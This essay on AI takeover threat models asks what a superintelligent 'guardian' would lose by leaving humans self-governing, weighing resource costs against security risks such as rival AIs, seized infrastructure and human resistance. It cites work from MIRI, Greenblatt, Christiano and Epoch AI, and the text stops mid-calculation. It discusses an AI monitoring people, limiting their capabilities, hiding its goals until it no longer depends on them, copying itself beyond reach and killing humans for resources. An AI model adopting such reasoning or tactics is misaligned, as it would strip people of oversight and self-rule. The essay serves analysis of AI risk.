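# The security cost of leaving humans self-governing under a superintelligence

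## What sparing human self-rule would cost in matter and energy

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Writers on AI risk have long asked what would happen to people if such a system, or a coordinated group of them, gained decisive power, meaning that no government or army could stop it. Most of that writing is about whether anyone would survive. A smaller share is about how the survivors would live and whether they could still govern themselves. Here, a *guardian* is a superintelligence, or a coordinated group of them, that holds decisive power and lets humans live. No AI holds such power today, and the arguments rest on physics, economics, analogy and a fair amount of guesswork.

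The Earth makes up a tiny share of the matter and energy within a superintelligent guardian's reach, so a common hope is that the guardian could leave humanity alone and give up almost nothing. One reply is that the land and sunlight people use would matter less to the guardian than the security risk they pose. Free people might build a second superintelligence with different goals, seize infrastructure or disrupt the guardian's plans. A guardian that could easily spare the Earth might refuse that risk, or accept it only after watching people closely and limiting what they can do. How much the risk matters depends partly on how much matter and energy the guardian would otherwise give up by sparing humans, so this section comes first.

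### Survival, welfare and self-rule

A guardian might grant people survival, welfare or self-rule, and people often shift between the three when arguing about AI. Survival means only that humans continue to exist in some form. Welfare is how well their lives go, including their health, comfort, company and length of life. Self-rule is the power of a human community to make, enforce and change its own laws and to choose its own future. A prisoner in a humane prison survives and may be comfortable, but has no say over the rules. A newly independent country can have self-rule and very little welfare.

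Several writers describe futures in which humans live well but hold little power. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists among its scenarios a benevolent dictator that governs and controls humans for their own benefit. The same paper says that keeping humans happy would probably take negligible resources for an advanced enough AI, but this estimate concerns only their welfare and could hold even under the dictator. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov thinks it likely that people will live as well as modest resources allow, but never get more than a sliver of the universe and lose the chance to grow into anything that could match the AIs in charge. He does not think this has to mean coercion. He thinks a superintelligence could form a background like the laws of physics, which people obey in every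 detail without having their will overridden.

Richard Ngo's *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) uses a more demanding concept than self-rule. He defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others act as your adversaries, and he applies it to families, communities and nations as well as individuals. No community under a guardian is autonomous in this sense, since the guardian could end it at will, but a community can still have self-rule while the stronger party holds back. Ngo's definition still helps explain the problem, because a cautious guardian would not want people to be able to carry out plans against an adversary's wishes. A likely compromise is *nominal self-rule*, in which parliaments, courts and elections still operate but the guardian has removed the most important powers or can veto their use.

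### Indifferent, slightly caring and benevolent guardians

What a guardian grants humans will depend on what it wants. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a system indifferent to human lives would destroy humanity more or less as a by-product. It could burn the biosphere for energy. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If the AI encloses the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's whole output, whatever remains on Earth freezes. The Sun would supply far more energy than the biosphere, but that is no reason for the AI to spare the biosphere, since it can take both.

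So an indifferent system will protect humans only if something outside its own preferences makes that worthwhile. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) suggests that dependence on human output could do so. While an AI needs that output, people can withhold it (zinc, in one of the paper's examples), and the prospect of losing it gives the AI a reason not to plunder. The paper makes an exception for a self-sufficient AI. A system with decisive power and its own robots would probably be self-sufficient, so this protection looks weakest in the case at issue.

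A slightly caring guardian gives people a small positive weight. It might give up a billionth of what it could have for their sake, but not a thousandth. A benevolent guardian wants human lives to go well and would give up a great deal for that, including a planet. It may still restrict people to prevent them from harming one another or the guardian itself.

### The abundance argument

The best-known number in the debate is the Earth's share of sunlight, and it is easy to check. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius r of about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres at a distance d of about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. The fraction of sunlight it intercepts is the area of that disc divided by the area of a full sphere at that distance:

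πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so a guardian that built a Dyson sphere and left a gap for the Earth would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy. The arithmetic is not in dispute, since Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and wants an international ban on developing superintelligence, uses the same figure in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), an essay against the abundance argument. Human bodies use much less energy than the Earth receives. Yudkowsky counts 100 watts per person and 800 gigawatts for everyone, or roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the planet.

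The AI's main loss, however, would be time rather than sunlight. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so an AI that sets out later reaches fewer of them. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, a podcast listener asks why an AI would not just go into space and leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky answers that it could if it wanted to, but that consuming what is nearby lets it colonise the universe slightly earlier.

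Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, estimated the delay in the discussion under Soares's post. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. An AI that builds as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat along the way, and he thought that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. In the very fast scenarios he associated with MIRI, which he found implausible, the delay would be days or hours. He considered the energy in the biosphere negligible. For comparison, he noted that a trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and that human societies would willingly spend far more on protecting the environment, or on honouring gods whose existence they doubt.

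Ryan Greenblatt took the estimate further in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where he works. He describes the post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the figures are his own judgement. They are still the most detailed in this debate, partly because, in the discussion under the post, he also estimated the resources that several ways of sparing people would require.

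| What the AI leaves to humans | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost |
|---|---|
| Existence as uploads (digital copies of human minds) only | About a trillionth of long-run resources, possibly less |
| Living bodies, in shelters if necessary | A delay of probably under a month and very likely under a year; well below a billionth |
| An intact Earth, with more of the growth in space | A delay of probably under a year; around a billionth or less |
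| A whole star, some decades later | Far below 10⁻²⁰ of all galactic resources |

An AI would lose far less by giving up one star than by waiting a month. Nesov estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could still colonise about 4 billion galaxies. A galaxy like ours has something like a hundred billion stars, so one star is a few parts in 10²¹ of the total. A delay loses it more because it shrinks the reachable region along its whole frontier. The sunlight figure resembles the billionth that Christiano and Greenblatt discuss only by coincidence, since the sunlight figure is a share of one star's output and the billionth is a share of everything the AI could ever reach.

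These low estimates assume a patient system without serious competitors. Greenblatt notes that if an AI discounts the future so steeply that it counts a month's delay as a loss of more than one part in a million, a slight concern for humans may not be enough to make it accept the delay. If several AIs are racing one another and cannot coordinate, each would lose a substantial share of the resources at stake by sparing humans. Christiano similarly argues that going a few days faster gains very little for a civilisation as a whole, but in a conflict it can win one faction a much larger share of what there is. Greenblatt also mentions that AIs could simply neglect to spare humans. Human organisations rarely get round to things that nobody regards as important, even when they would take few resources, though he thinks AIs in the middle of a vast industrial expansion might do better.

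The economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), proposes speeding up the development of outer space, which is hostile to humans but much less so to robots, so that people and AIs compete less for the same scarce resources. A superintelligence would then give up less by sparing the Earth, but this would not give it a reason to do so.

### A small price and no reason to pay it

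Yudkowsky's essay is about that missing reason. He writes that asking a superintelligence to leave a gap in its Dyson sphere is like asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.18 out of his $170 billion fortune. The proportion is the same, and Arnault would say no. His wealth means he could pay, but it gives him no motive to. Even if he gave $77 each to randomly chosen goals until his money ran out, he would fund fewer than three billion of them, and there are many more possible goals than that.

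Yudkowsky argues that offering something in return would not make the request succeed. To sell Arnault a cookie for $77, you need him to want it and to be unable to get one for less elsewhere. Defenders of trade between humans and AIs cite comparative advantage, the economic result that even a country worse at producing everything can gain from exchange, but this result assumes that both parties continue to exist. It did not keep horses from the glue factory once cars arrived. Nor does it imply that people can make more out of a patch of sunlight than a superintelligence could, and an AI that can make more out of the sunlight gains by taking it.

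In the discussion under *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, readers objected to the example of asking the billionaire Arnault for money. One pointed out that Arnault has given eight-figure sums to charity, and another put the total at around $100 million, more than a million times the sum in the example. A third thought the example misdescribed the request, because humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift. A defender replied that an earlier version of the essay had used Bill Gates and had addressed his philanthropy by arguing that he gives for his own purposes, not to whoever happens to ask.

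The charity figures weaken Yudkowsky's illustration more than his argument. He argues only that the size of the solar system doesn't make the Earth safe, and he is right, because an agent that wants more energy and cares about nothing on Earth does slightly better by taking the Earth's sunlight too. But Arnault's giving does show that a mind with some concern for others may spend far more than a billionth of its wealth on them. The abundance argument therefore also needs a premise about motive, and the motive has to work in a particular way.

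### Whether slight caring buys a slight share

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about an 85 per cent chance that they have at least a slight motivation to keep humans alive, and about a 70 per cent chance that this motivation exists and proves sufficient. He puts the chance of a large motivation, one worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, at perhaps 30 per cent. The motivation might come from the AI's own preferences, or from other parties who would give the AI something in return for keeping humans alive. These might include aliens the AI expects to meet, or distant agents with whom it can make only an "acausal" bargain, in which each side predicts what the other would do and acts accordingly without any contact.

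Others start from much lower probabilities. A commenter under the same post put the chance that AI would care at all at 10 to 15 per cent at most. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares grant that survival is possible but consider it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone. Greenblatt himself later gave only about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough about keeping humans alive, for its own sake, to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on it, and he relied more on trade. All these numbers summarise intuitions, because nobody has data on the question.

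In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, a critic calls it a fallacy to infer that an AI that cares slightly about humans would give them a small share of its resources. Even a billionth of the reachable universe may be a whole galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys peaches every time, rather than spending one per cent of the shopping budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that liked the idea of a preserved Earth, but liked something else more, would choose the other thing for every galaxy, including ours. The critic adds that long plans make this worse, because each further step is another chance for the AI to choose what it prefers.

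Greenblatt replies that by caring he means an agent's willingness to make small sacrifices in the decisions it actually faces, even after it learns that it is extremely rich. People are often like this, he says, and even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on a planet to gain an extra galaxy. He concedes that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would spare neither humans nor aliens.

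Let R be everything the AI could reach and c the fraction it loses by sparing humans. An agent that sets aside a fixed share s of its resources for people spares them whenever s is at least c, however large R is. An agent that values people at a fixed amount v, in the same units as its resources, spares them only when v is at least cR. If c is one billionth and R is 4 billion galaxies, v must be at least four galaxies, which is more than a faint preference would amount to. The abundance argument therefore works for the first kind of agent but offers almost no reassurance about the second.

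The critic thinks that fixed shares describe humans and parliaments reasonably well but are a bad fit for agents produced by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour. Another participant went further and argued that setting aside fixed shares would cripple an advanced mind's general abilities. Greenblatt finds it far from obvious that advanced minds would care only about how matter ends up. A further objection is that even if an AI does set shares aside, humans may be one of an enormous number of things to which it would like to give a billionth of its resources, and the delay needed to save them would leave less for the rest. The human evidence favours Greenblatt, but it comes from a single species and does not settle how a very different kind of mind would use its resources.

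Even if he is right and the share exists, it may not go to self-rule. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". They expect the AI's other preferences to distort this one, much as people who love nature might still edit out parasites that eat their hosts alive. The phrase also has many readings. An AI might grant each person wishes but keep people apart so that they cannot kill one another. It might govern humanity forever by the values of the 2020s, or let people change while steering the changes to its own taste. It might put digitised minds in a small simulated world and leave them alone until one of them becomes its permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions. People would survive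 in most of them and have something like welfare in a few, but hardly any would count as a community choosing its own laws and future.

Payment by outsiders has the same weakness. One of Greenblatt's critics in the discussion doubted that distant buyers would care about human agency as well as human well-being. Some might prefer a pristine copy of humanity in storage, or a pleasant zoo arranged partly for other purposes. Greenblatt found it surprising that the highest bidder would want something that people regard as close to death. But buyers could reject anything close to death and still choose a zoo, where people would live without governing themselves.

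### What the estimates leave out

The low figures are mostly estimates of the resources needed to keep humans alive, not to leave them self-governing. Uploads and shelters, the two ways of preserving present-day people that need the fewest resources, would take away their choice of where and in what form to live. Greenblatt says explicitly that humans who survive a takeover would still be disempowered. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described people in that position as pets at best, who might have wide freedom in their personal lives but would no longer influence where civilisation went. Another replied that being a happy pet is better than being dead, which is hard to dispute but doesn't address whether humans would govern themselves.

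A superintelligence willing to keep Earth intact could let the people on it govern themselves for almost no extra matter or energy, as long as they live within a fixed allotment. People who write their own laws need no more food than people who obey someone else's. Keeping Earth intact would take perhaps a billionth of the Sun's output, and reserving a star for later growth would take a negligible share of the universe's resources. Self-rule would require substantially more only if humanity also claimed the right to expand without limit, which would mean dividing the universe between humans and the superintelligence.

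But the estimates also assume that people cannot interfere. Greenblatt defines takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power, and his figures for industrial delay apply once they have it. He treats as a separate danger the case where an AI's dominance is incomplete, humans still threaten it slightly, and it kills most of them to hold on to power. He says an extremely small motivation to keep people alive is unlikely to prevent this. Nesov calls sparing humanity cheap if the AI has a strong enough advantage over it, including over any future dangers it might pose. In the same discussion, a critic came to agree with Greenblatt that one star would be a trivial gift, but added a condition: "modulo making sure we can't somehow mess up the rest of it's plans". The critic thought this would not be hard to arrange. Still, preventing interference is a separate burden from giving up the star, and it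 shouldn't be called cheap until someone has worked out what it involves.

Two terms keep the expenses apart. The *resource cost* of sparing humans is the matter, energy and time a guardian gives up by doing so. The *security cost* is the guardian's expected loss from what free humans might do, plus what it spends to reduce that loss. In the simplest case, with a single possible disaster,

security cost = p × L + m

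where L is the size of the loss, m is the spending on precautions, and p is the *residual risk*, the chance of harm that remains after those precautions. If the disaster would cost the guardian everything it hopes to have, a residual risk of one in a billion is already as expensive as the billionth it gave up to keep the Earth intact. That comparison is an illustration and not an estimate of the real risk.

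The full argument then runs as follows.

1. A guardian holds decisive power and has some reason, from its own preferences or from someone else's payment, to let humans live.
2. The resource cost of leaving humans to govern themselves is a tiny share of what the guardian can reach.
3. People who govern themselves keep powers that could hurt the guardian. They might seize infrastructure, disrupt its plans or build a *rival AI*, a second superintelligence whose goals conflict with the guardian's. (Soares already points out that a species which has built one superintelligence can build another.)
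4. The security cost of leaving those powers in human hands exceeds the resource cost, and may exceed what the guardian is willing to pay.
5. A human promise not to use the powers does not remove the danger, because people may later have both the reason and the ability to break it.
6. The guardian can reduce the danger through *monitoring*, which is observation of people, machines or research to detect a threat before it matures, and through *capability limits*, which are restrictions on what humans can build, own, learn or become.
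7. Monitoring and limits strong enough to satisfy the guardian remove some of the powers that matter most to self-rule, or make them subject to its veto.

If all seven premises hold, a guardian could keep humans alive and treat them well while leaving them only nominal self-rule. How much each premise matters depends on the guardian. An indifferent one fails the first unless somebody compensates it, and then people get as much freedom as that party wants them to have. The fourth matters most for a slightly caring guardian, which has set aside perhaps a billionth of its resources for humanity, an amount that even a small risk can use up. A benevolent guardian can accept a much larger loss for human freedom, but a rival AI would also threaten the people in its care, and its concern for them could lead it to tighten control. Defenders of abundance dispute the fourth premise most strongly. Christiano,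 for example, thinks that policing humans would take almost no resources.

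## What free humans could do to a guardian

Whether policing humans would take so few resources depends on how much harm free people could do. They might build a rival AI, seize the machines and supplies a guardian relies on, or obstruct its plans. The seriousness of each threat depends on how developed the guardian is. A *young guardian* could defeat any government or army but still relies on people to run power stations, make chips and repair equipment. A *mature guardian* has its own industry, perhaps much of it off Earth, and needs nothing that people make. A guardian could stay young for years, because winning a war takes different abilities from keeping the power on afterwards.

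### Building a rival AI

The best-known statement of this threat is a short passage in Soares's 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*. After arguing that an indifferent AI would kill people for resources, he adds a separate reason. Humanity alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but people who have just built one could build another if nobody stopped them, and that one might be strong enough to cause trouble. The first AI could make all its infrastructure robust against whatever humans build next, or watch people closely enough to catch every attempt despite their efforts to hide it. Soares thinks taking humanity apart for materials would be easier than either.

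A guardian that wants humans alive would look for a milder remedy, but Soares's premise about what humans can do still applies. A commenter on his post suggested that an AI worried about rivals could destroy human technology and leave the humans. The commenter argued that people are biologically much the same as they were 200,000 years ago, and that eight billion people without technology would not build a superintelligence any time soon, but admitted that most people depend on global supply chains to stay alive. The survivors could still govern themselves, but they could not choose any future that needed machines.

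To build a rival, people would need a working training method, enough chips and electricity to carry it out, and enough time before the guardian stepped in. The rival could hurt the guardian without defeating it, either by claiming galaxies that the guardian meant to reach or by making it divert resources from expansion to defence.

Another reader doubted that humans could produce anything worth worrying about. The reader argued that a superintelligence would be much better than humanity at building new superintelligences, so it should worry more about whether its own successors will share its goals. Humans could not compete without a close alliance with existing superintelligent AIs. On this view, Soares's argument applies only to the transition before the AI's dominance is complete. Someone replied that a superintelligence can have more than one problem at a time. The reader agreed, but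 thought human-built rivals would matter only under a modified "low ceiling conjecture". The usual conjecture is that intelligence cannot go far beyond the human level. The modified version sets the limit somewhat higher, so an AI could quickly become superintelligent but could not then keep extending its lead.

The reply is probably right about relative strength. A low ceiling would make human-built rivals dangerous, but they may be dangerous even without one. A weaker rival could still do damage if attack turned out to be much easier than defence in some area, and nobody knows whether it would. The guardian can design and test its own successors, whereas people building a rival would choose its goals and hide the work. Still, a rival that is years behind would be more like an unusually capable group of humans than an equal.

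### How long a head start lasts

The present AI industry offers some evidence on how quickly others catch up with a leader. Training a model takes *compute*, meaning arithmetic operations on chips, and better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares estimates of the rate of this reduction from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends; Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic; and Gundlach and colleagues. The estimates imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of roughly three to four each year.

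More recent estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level, and estimates that it falls about 60-fold a year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought this was too high, but that threefold a year was too low. After three years, a threefold annual fall would cut the compute requirement to one twenty-seventh, and a tenfold annual fall would cut it to a thousandth.

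Ho does not trust the exact figures, including his own. Published estimates run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, since companies often don't disclose their training compute and models become too capable for the tests researchers use to compare them. There is also reason to expect slower progress from a small group of humans under a guardian, because some improvements help mainly in large training runs. In one comparison Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. People with few chips would miss much of that gain. Unless they could copy the guardian's improvements, they would also have to find new ones without the researchers and budgets of today's industry.

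Humans could also build something as capable as the guardian was when it took power and still be far behind the guardian itself. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader's compute keeps growing at that rate and its software improves tenfold a year. Its effective compute, which combines the two, then grows fiftyfold a year. A group that learned of every software improvement but never got more chips would gain only tenfold a year. After three years the group could do a thousand times as much as at the start, but it would have fallen behind the leader by a further factor of 125.

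Open-weight models give a more direct measure of how ability spreads. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run it. Epoch AI measured how far these models trailed the best closed ones in general ability in early 2026, and its *Open-weight models* gives earlier and later findings. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of test questions, some public and some private.

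| What the researchers measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Hacking ability, models from January to September 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking ability, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
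| Public test questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private test questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The trend is unclear, since the general gap widened slightly while AISI's gap in hacking narrowed. The longer lag on private questions suggests that the public ones may overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers can train for them. Still, every figure is under a year. If one developer's system became a guardian tomorrow, other developers might be only months from building something similar, and the guardian would have to stop them or outgrow their systems in that time.

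It is harder to say how quickly the guardian could outgrow them. Once AI does the research that improves AI, progress could keep accelerating. Ho explains that this depends on whether each increase in research effort yields a more than proportional improvement in software, and existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could be limited by how well they can divide their work and combine the results. In the 2023 discussion under Soares's post, one participant expected less than six months between human-level AI and superintelligence, while another thought shortages of energy, materials and robots would leave time for several competing groups. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that even the fairly extreme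 forecast *AI 2027* has several AIs gaining power over years. A rival would remain a serious threat for longer if the leading AI pulled ahead slowly.

The industry figures also come from conditions that a guardian could end. AI developers who trail the leaders today can study published research, hire people from leading companies and train on the answers of leading models. A guardian that kept its methods secret would offer humans none of this. It could also deny them chips and electricity, but that would itself limit their self-rule.

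### Why human-owned AI tools matter

Self-governing people are a much smaller threat without advanced AI, because they would have to repeat decades of research at human speed. People who kept their own AI tools could run many automated researchers at once and use the existing models to help train new ones.

One way to do this is *distillation*, in which developers train a model to imitate a more capable one. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the ability of the language model BERT while using about 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation mostly passes on existing ability, so it would not by itself let people surpass the guardian. But it could let a community that kept one strong model make many specialised ones on modest hardware. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of leading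 systems within a year.

Taking these tools away once people had them would be difficult. AISI points out that developers who release a model's weights can never withdraw it, since people can copy the files, remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines where no one can monitor it. A new guardian would therefore start in a world already full of capable models. It might find and delete most of the copies, or make them useless by controlling the large computers that a serious rival would need.

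AI tools would also be a large part of ordinary self-rule. A community might want them for medicine, teaching, defence or running its courts, and it would hardly control its own future if it depended on the guardian for all of these. Without their own tools, humans could not check much of what the guardian told them. A human government would therefore rely most for its independence on the same technology that would make it most dangerous.

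### Seizing infrastructure

A young guardian would be vulnerable in a simpler way, because it would still depend on people for chips and electricity. Yudkowsky has remarked that losing to a powerful AI could look like everybody on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replies that in something like today's economy the AI would probably lose too. Power stations need human operators and a steady supply of spare parts. The chips that run AI models last only about five to seven years, and replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with a few key companies at each step in different parts of the world. Much of the necessary skill is known only to engineers who learned it through apprenticeship and practice.

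A superintelligence might work out how to make advanced chips by itself, but AI Impacts argues that it could not be confident of success without trying. Robots with hands as good as ours would help, but most people have hands and cannot make advanced chips. To practise first, the AI would need a private chip industry, which humans would be far more likely to notice than a hidden goal. It might persuade or enslave the people with the right skills, but it would need all of them, across the world. The argument also assumes that the AI has long-term goals. Without such goals, it might not care about its own survival, but it would also have less reason to seize power.

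The argument is about killing everyone, but it also implies that living people could resist. They would need very little that they don't already have. Workers could refuse to run the grid or make replacement parts, or a government could take control of the data centres in its territory. A loss of electricity would affect the guardian at once, and a halt in chip production would affect it over several years. Rebuilding would also be slow. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres, which use about a gigawatt of power, take about two years to build, even with the whole human economy supplying the parts.

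A commenter on the AI Impacts post agreed that a power-seeking AI would need the Earth to stay habitable for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long. The commenter argued that the post exaggerates the obstacles because it doesn't seriously address how an AI would try to get around them. A young guardian might stockpile chips, stay on good terms with a small group of skilled workers, or make its most important operations run on fewer resources. These steps wouldn't end its dependence immediately, but they could considerably shorten the dangerous period.

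Humans may not realise that they have this power while it lasts. The Spectator's discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book notes that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first, and that having to trick or bribe them would show that they could still shut it down. But the AI might also copy itself to other computers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that an AI that wants to preserve itself would probably first end its dependence on humans and then make sure that they cannot disable it. While it is weaker than they are, it has reason to hide its goals, so people might not learn that they were living under a guardian until it no longer needed anything from them.

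Humans could also use their own AI tools to attack the guardian's software. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open-weight model had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A young guardian would run partly on flawed software that humans wrote. It would probably be much better than its attackers at finding and repairing the flaws, but it would have a great many systems to repair.

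The infrastructure threat fades as the guardian builds its own industry. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another part of the online supplement to their book, that humans would only slow a superintelligence down if it were building a power plant. Once the guardian can make and replace everything itself, a strike does not harm it, and if people seize a factory, it loses only that factory. If most of its equipment is in space, people cannot reach that equipment. It would be vulnerable only if it chose to leave something irreplaceable on Earth.

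### Disrupting the guardian's plans

People could also hurt a guardian without controlling anything it needs, by making its plans slower or harder to carry out. Greenblatt considers futures in which an AI's industry expands so fast that it ruins the climate and kills many people as a side effect. In 2026 a critic of Greenblatt's fatality estimates argued that people faced with boiling oceans would resist desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. The critic sees few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions yet tolerates the survivors, because it would tolerate them only if they caused very little inconvenience.

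The critic adds that human defences tend to work fairly well and then fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until too many patients arrive, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. By this reasoning, a guardian's early conflicts with humanity would probably end in either the guardian's defeat or the near-extinction of humanity.

This forecast is about takeovers and would not fully apply to people whose lives the guardian protects. A guardian that kept the Earth livable would remove the strongest motive for desperate resistance. But people have often fought for independence when nobody was trying to kill them, so some would probably resist anyway. The critic's point about survivors applies more strongly here, because anyone who lives on under a guardian must be either harmless to it or valuable enough that it tolerates the trouble they cause.

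Human and animal history also suggests that a guardian might leave people alone. Strong groups often leave weaker ones alone because a desperate opponent can do damage out of proportion to its numbers, and because the strong have better uses for their effort. Greater ability makes it easier to avoid an opponent as well as to destroy one. A guardian could do much of its work far from the Earth and leave people to their quarrels. But moving away is poor protection against a rival AI, which could follow.

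Delay is probably the most realistic harm that unarmed resistance could do. Greenblatt estimates that keeping the Earth intact would probably delay a guardian by less than a year, so humans who obstructed mines and launch sites for several months might cause a similar delay. They would have only a short time to do this, because once the first self-copying probes have left the solar system, nothing people do to a launch site can slow them down.

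Humans would have more influence if several powerful AIs existed. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* begins with a case in which humans can credibly punish a superintelligence, then considers cases that are progressively worse for them. In the second, the local AI is too strong to punish but must compete with rivals for what humans produce. In the next it has no rivals, and in the worst case it also has no long-term stake in humanity's future. When AIs compete, people can gain by choosing which one to work for, even though they could not defeat any of them. They might also offer one AI land, labour or information in return for protection from another, which could give them the alliance that Soares's critic thought they would need.

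Competing AIs might prefer to deal with one another rather than with humans, though. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, one participant compared them to the European colonial powers, which fought among themselves constantly and still subdued the peoples they met. Another saw no reason why AIs should find it easier to cooperate with each other than with humans, especially if some had minds built like ours. Much would depend on whether humans had anything left to offer. If the guardian had already defeated or absorbed every rival, humans would have no other AI to turn to unless they built one.

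Any power to disrupt a guardian also gives people something to bargain with, whether or not they use it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* observes that deals between humans tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, and that there may be no such balance with a sufficiently intelligent AI. A young guardian that needed the grid might promise a great deal to keep it running, but a mature one would have little reason to offer anything for cooperation it no longer needed. It might still offer people something in return for not building a rival, though it could also prevent them from building one.

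### Which threats last

For a young guardian, the loss of infrastructure is probably the most serious single threat, because people already control power stations and chip factories and could act before anyone had built a new superintelligence. A rival AI ranks second, or first if another developer is only weeks from finishing one. Resistance and delay rank third, but an alliance between a human government and a rival AI would combine all of these threats and would probably be the greatest danger. In the discussion under Soares's post, Christiano similarly distinguishes weak AIs from very powerful ones. He says a weak AI might find killing most humans the easiest way to win a conflict, or have no other way to make them harmless, but he regards the problem as negligible for a very powerful AI.

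A mature guardian would treat a rival AI built by humans as the main threat. Strikes and seizures would no longer affect it much, and human resistance could disrupt only whatever activity it still had on or near the Earth. A rival could improve and copy itself, so the harm it could do is not limited by what humans can do. Even so, it might be a small threat to a guardian with a head start of many years and control of nearly all the available energy. If intelligence has a low ceiling, the threat would last much longer, because a human-built system could eventually come close to the guardian's level.

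## How a guardian would weigh the risk

A ranking of threats does not tell a guardian how much freedom to allow, because even the worst threat may be too unlikely to matter. With everything measured as a share of the guardian's whole future, the formula for the security cost becomes

security cost = (probability of harm × share of the future lost) + spending on precautions

A full calculation would need a separate term for each threat, but a single disaster is enough to see how the sum behaves.

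### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrations, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose a guardian leaves people entirely unpoliced. There is a one-in-a-million chance that they ever do it serious harm, and the harm would take away 1 per cent of its future. It spends nothing on precautions, so its security cost is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² + 0 = 10⁻⁸

That is one part in a hundred million, or about 22 times the fraction of sunlight that the Earth intercepts. For a guardian that expects to colonise other galaxies, the better comparison is with the resources it would lose through the delay of keeping the Earth intact, which Greenblatt put at around a billionth of its total or less. The risk in the example is still about ten times larger.

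The result depends heavily on the estimated chance of harm, which could be wrong by a factor of thousands in either direction. If the loss stays at 1 per cent, the security cost is lower than the sunlight figure when the chance of harm is below about one in 22 million. Nobody knows how much safety a given lead in computing power provides, though an optimist might expect a mature guardian's lead to keep the chance that low without any policing.

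The probability also has to cover the guardian's whole future. If people live beside it for a million years, keeping the total risk to one in a million requires an average annual risk of about one in a trillion. That is a demanding standard for a species that does its own research and changes its own laws. But the possible loss shrinks over time. A rival AI built in the first decade could compete for most of the reachable universe, while one built a million years later would start up to a million light years behind the guardian's probes. Most of the expected loss therefore comes from the early years.

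### The argument that policing costs almost nothing

Christiano's objection is that a guardian could make the risk far smaller than one in a million for a trivial outlay. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he writes that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humanity. If the guardian only just meets both limits, and the loss is again 1 per cent, its security cost is

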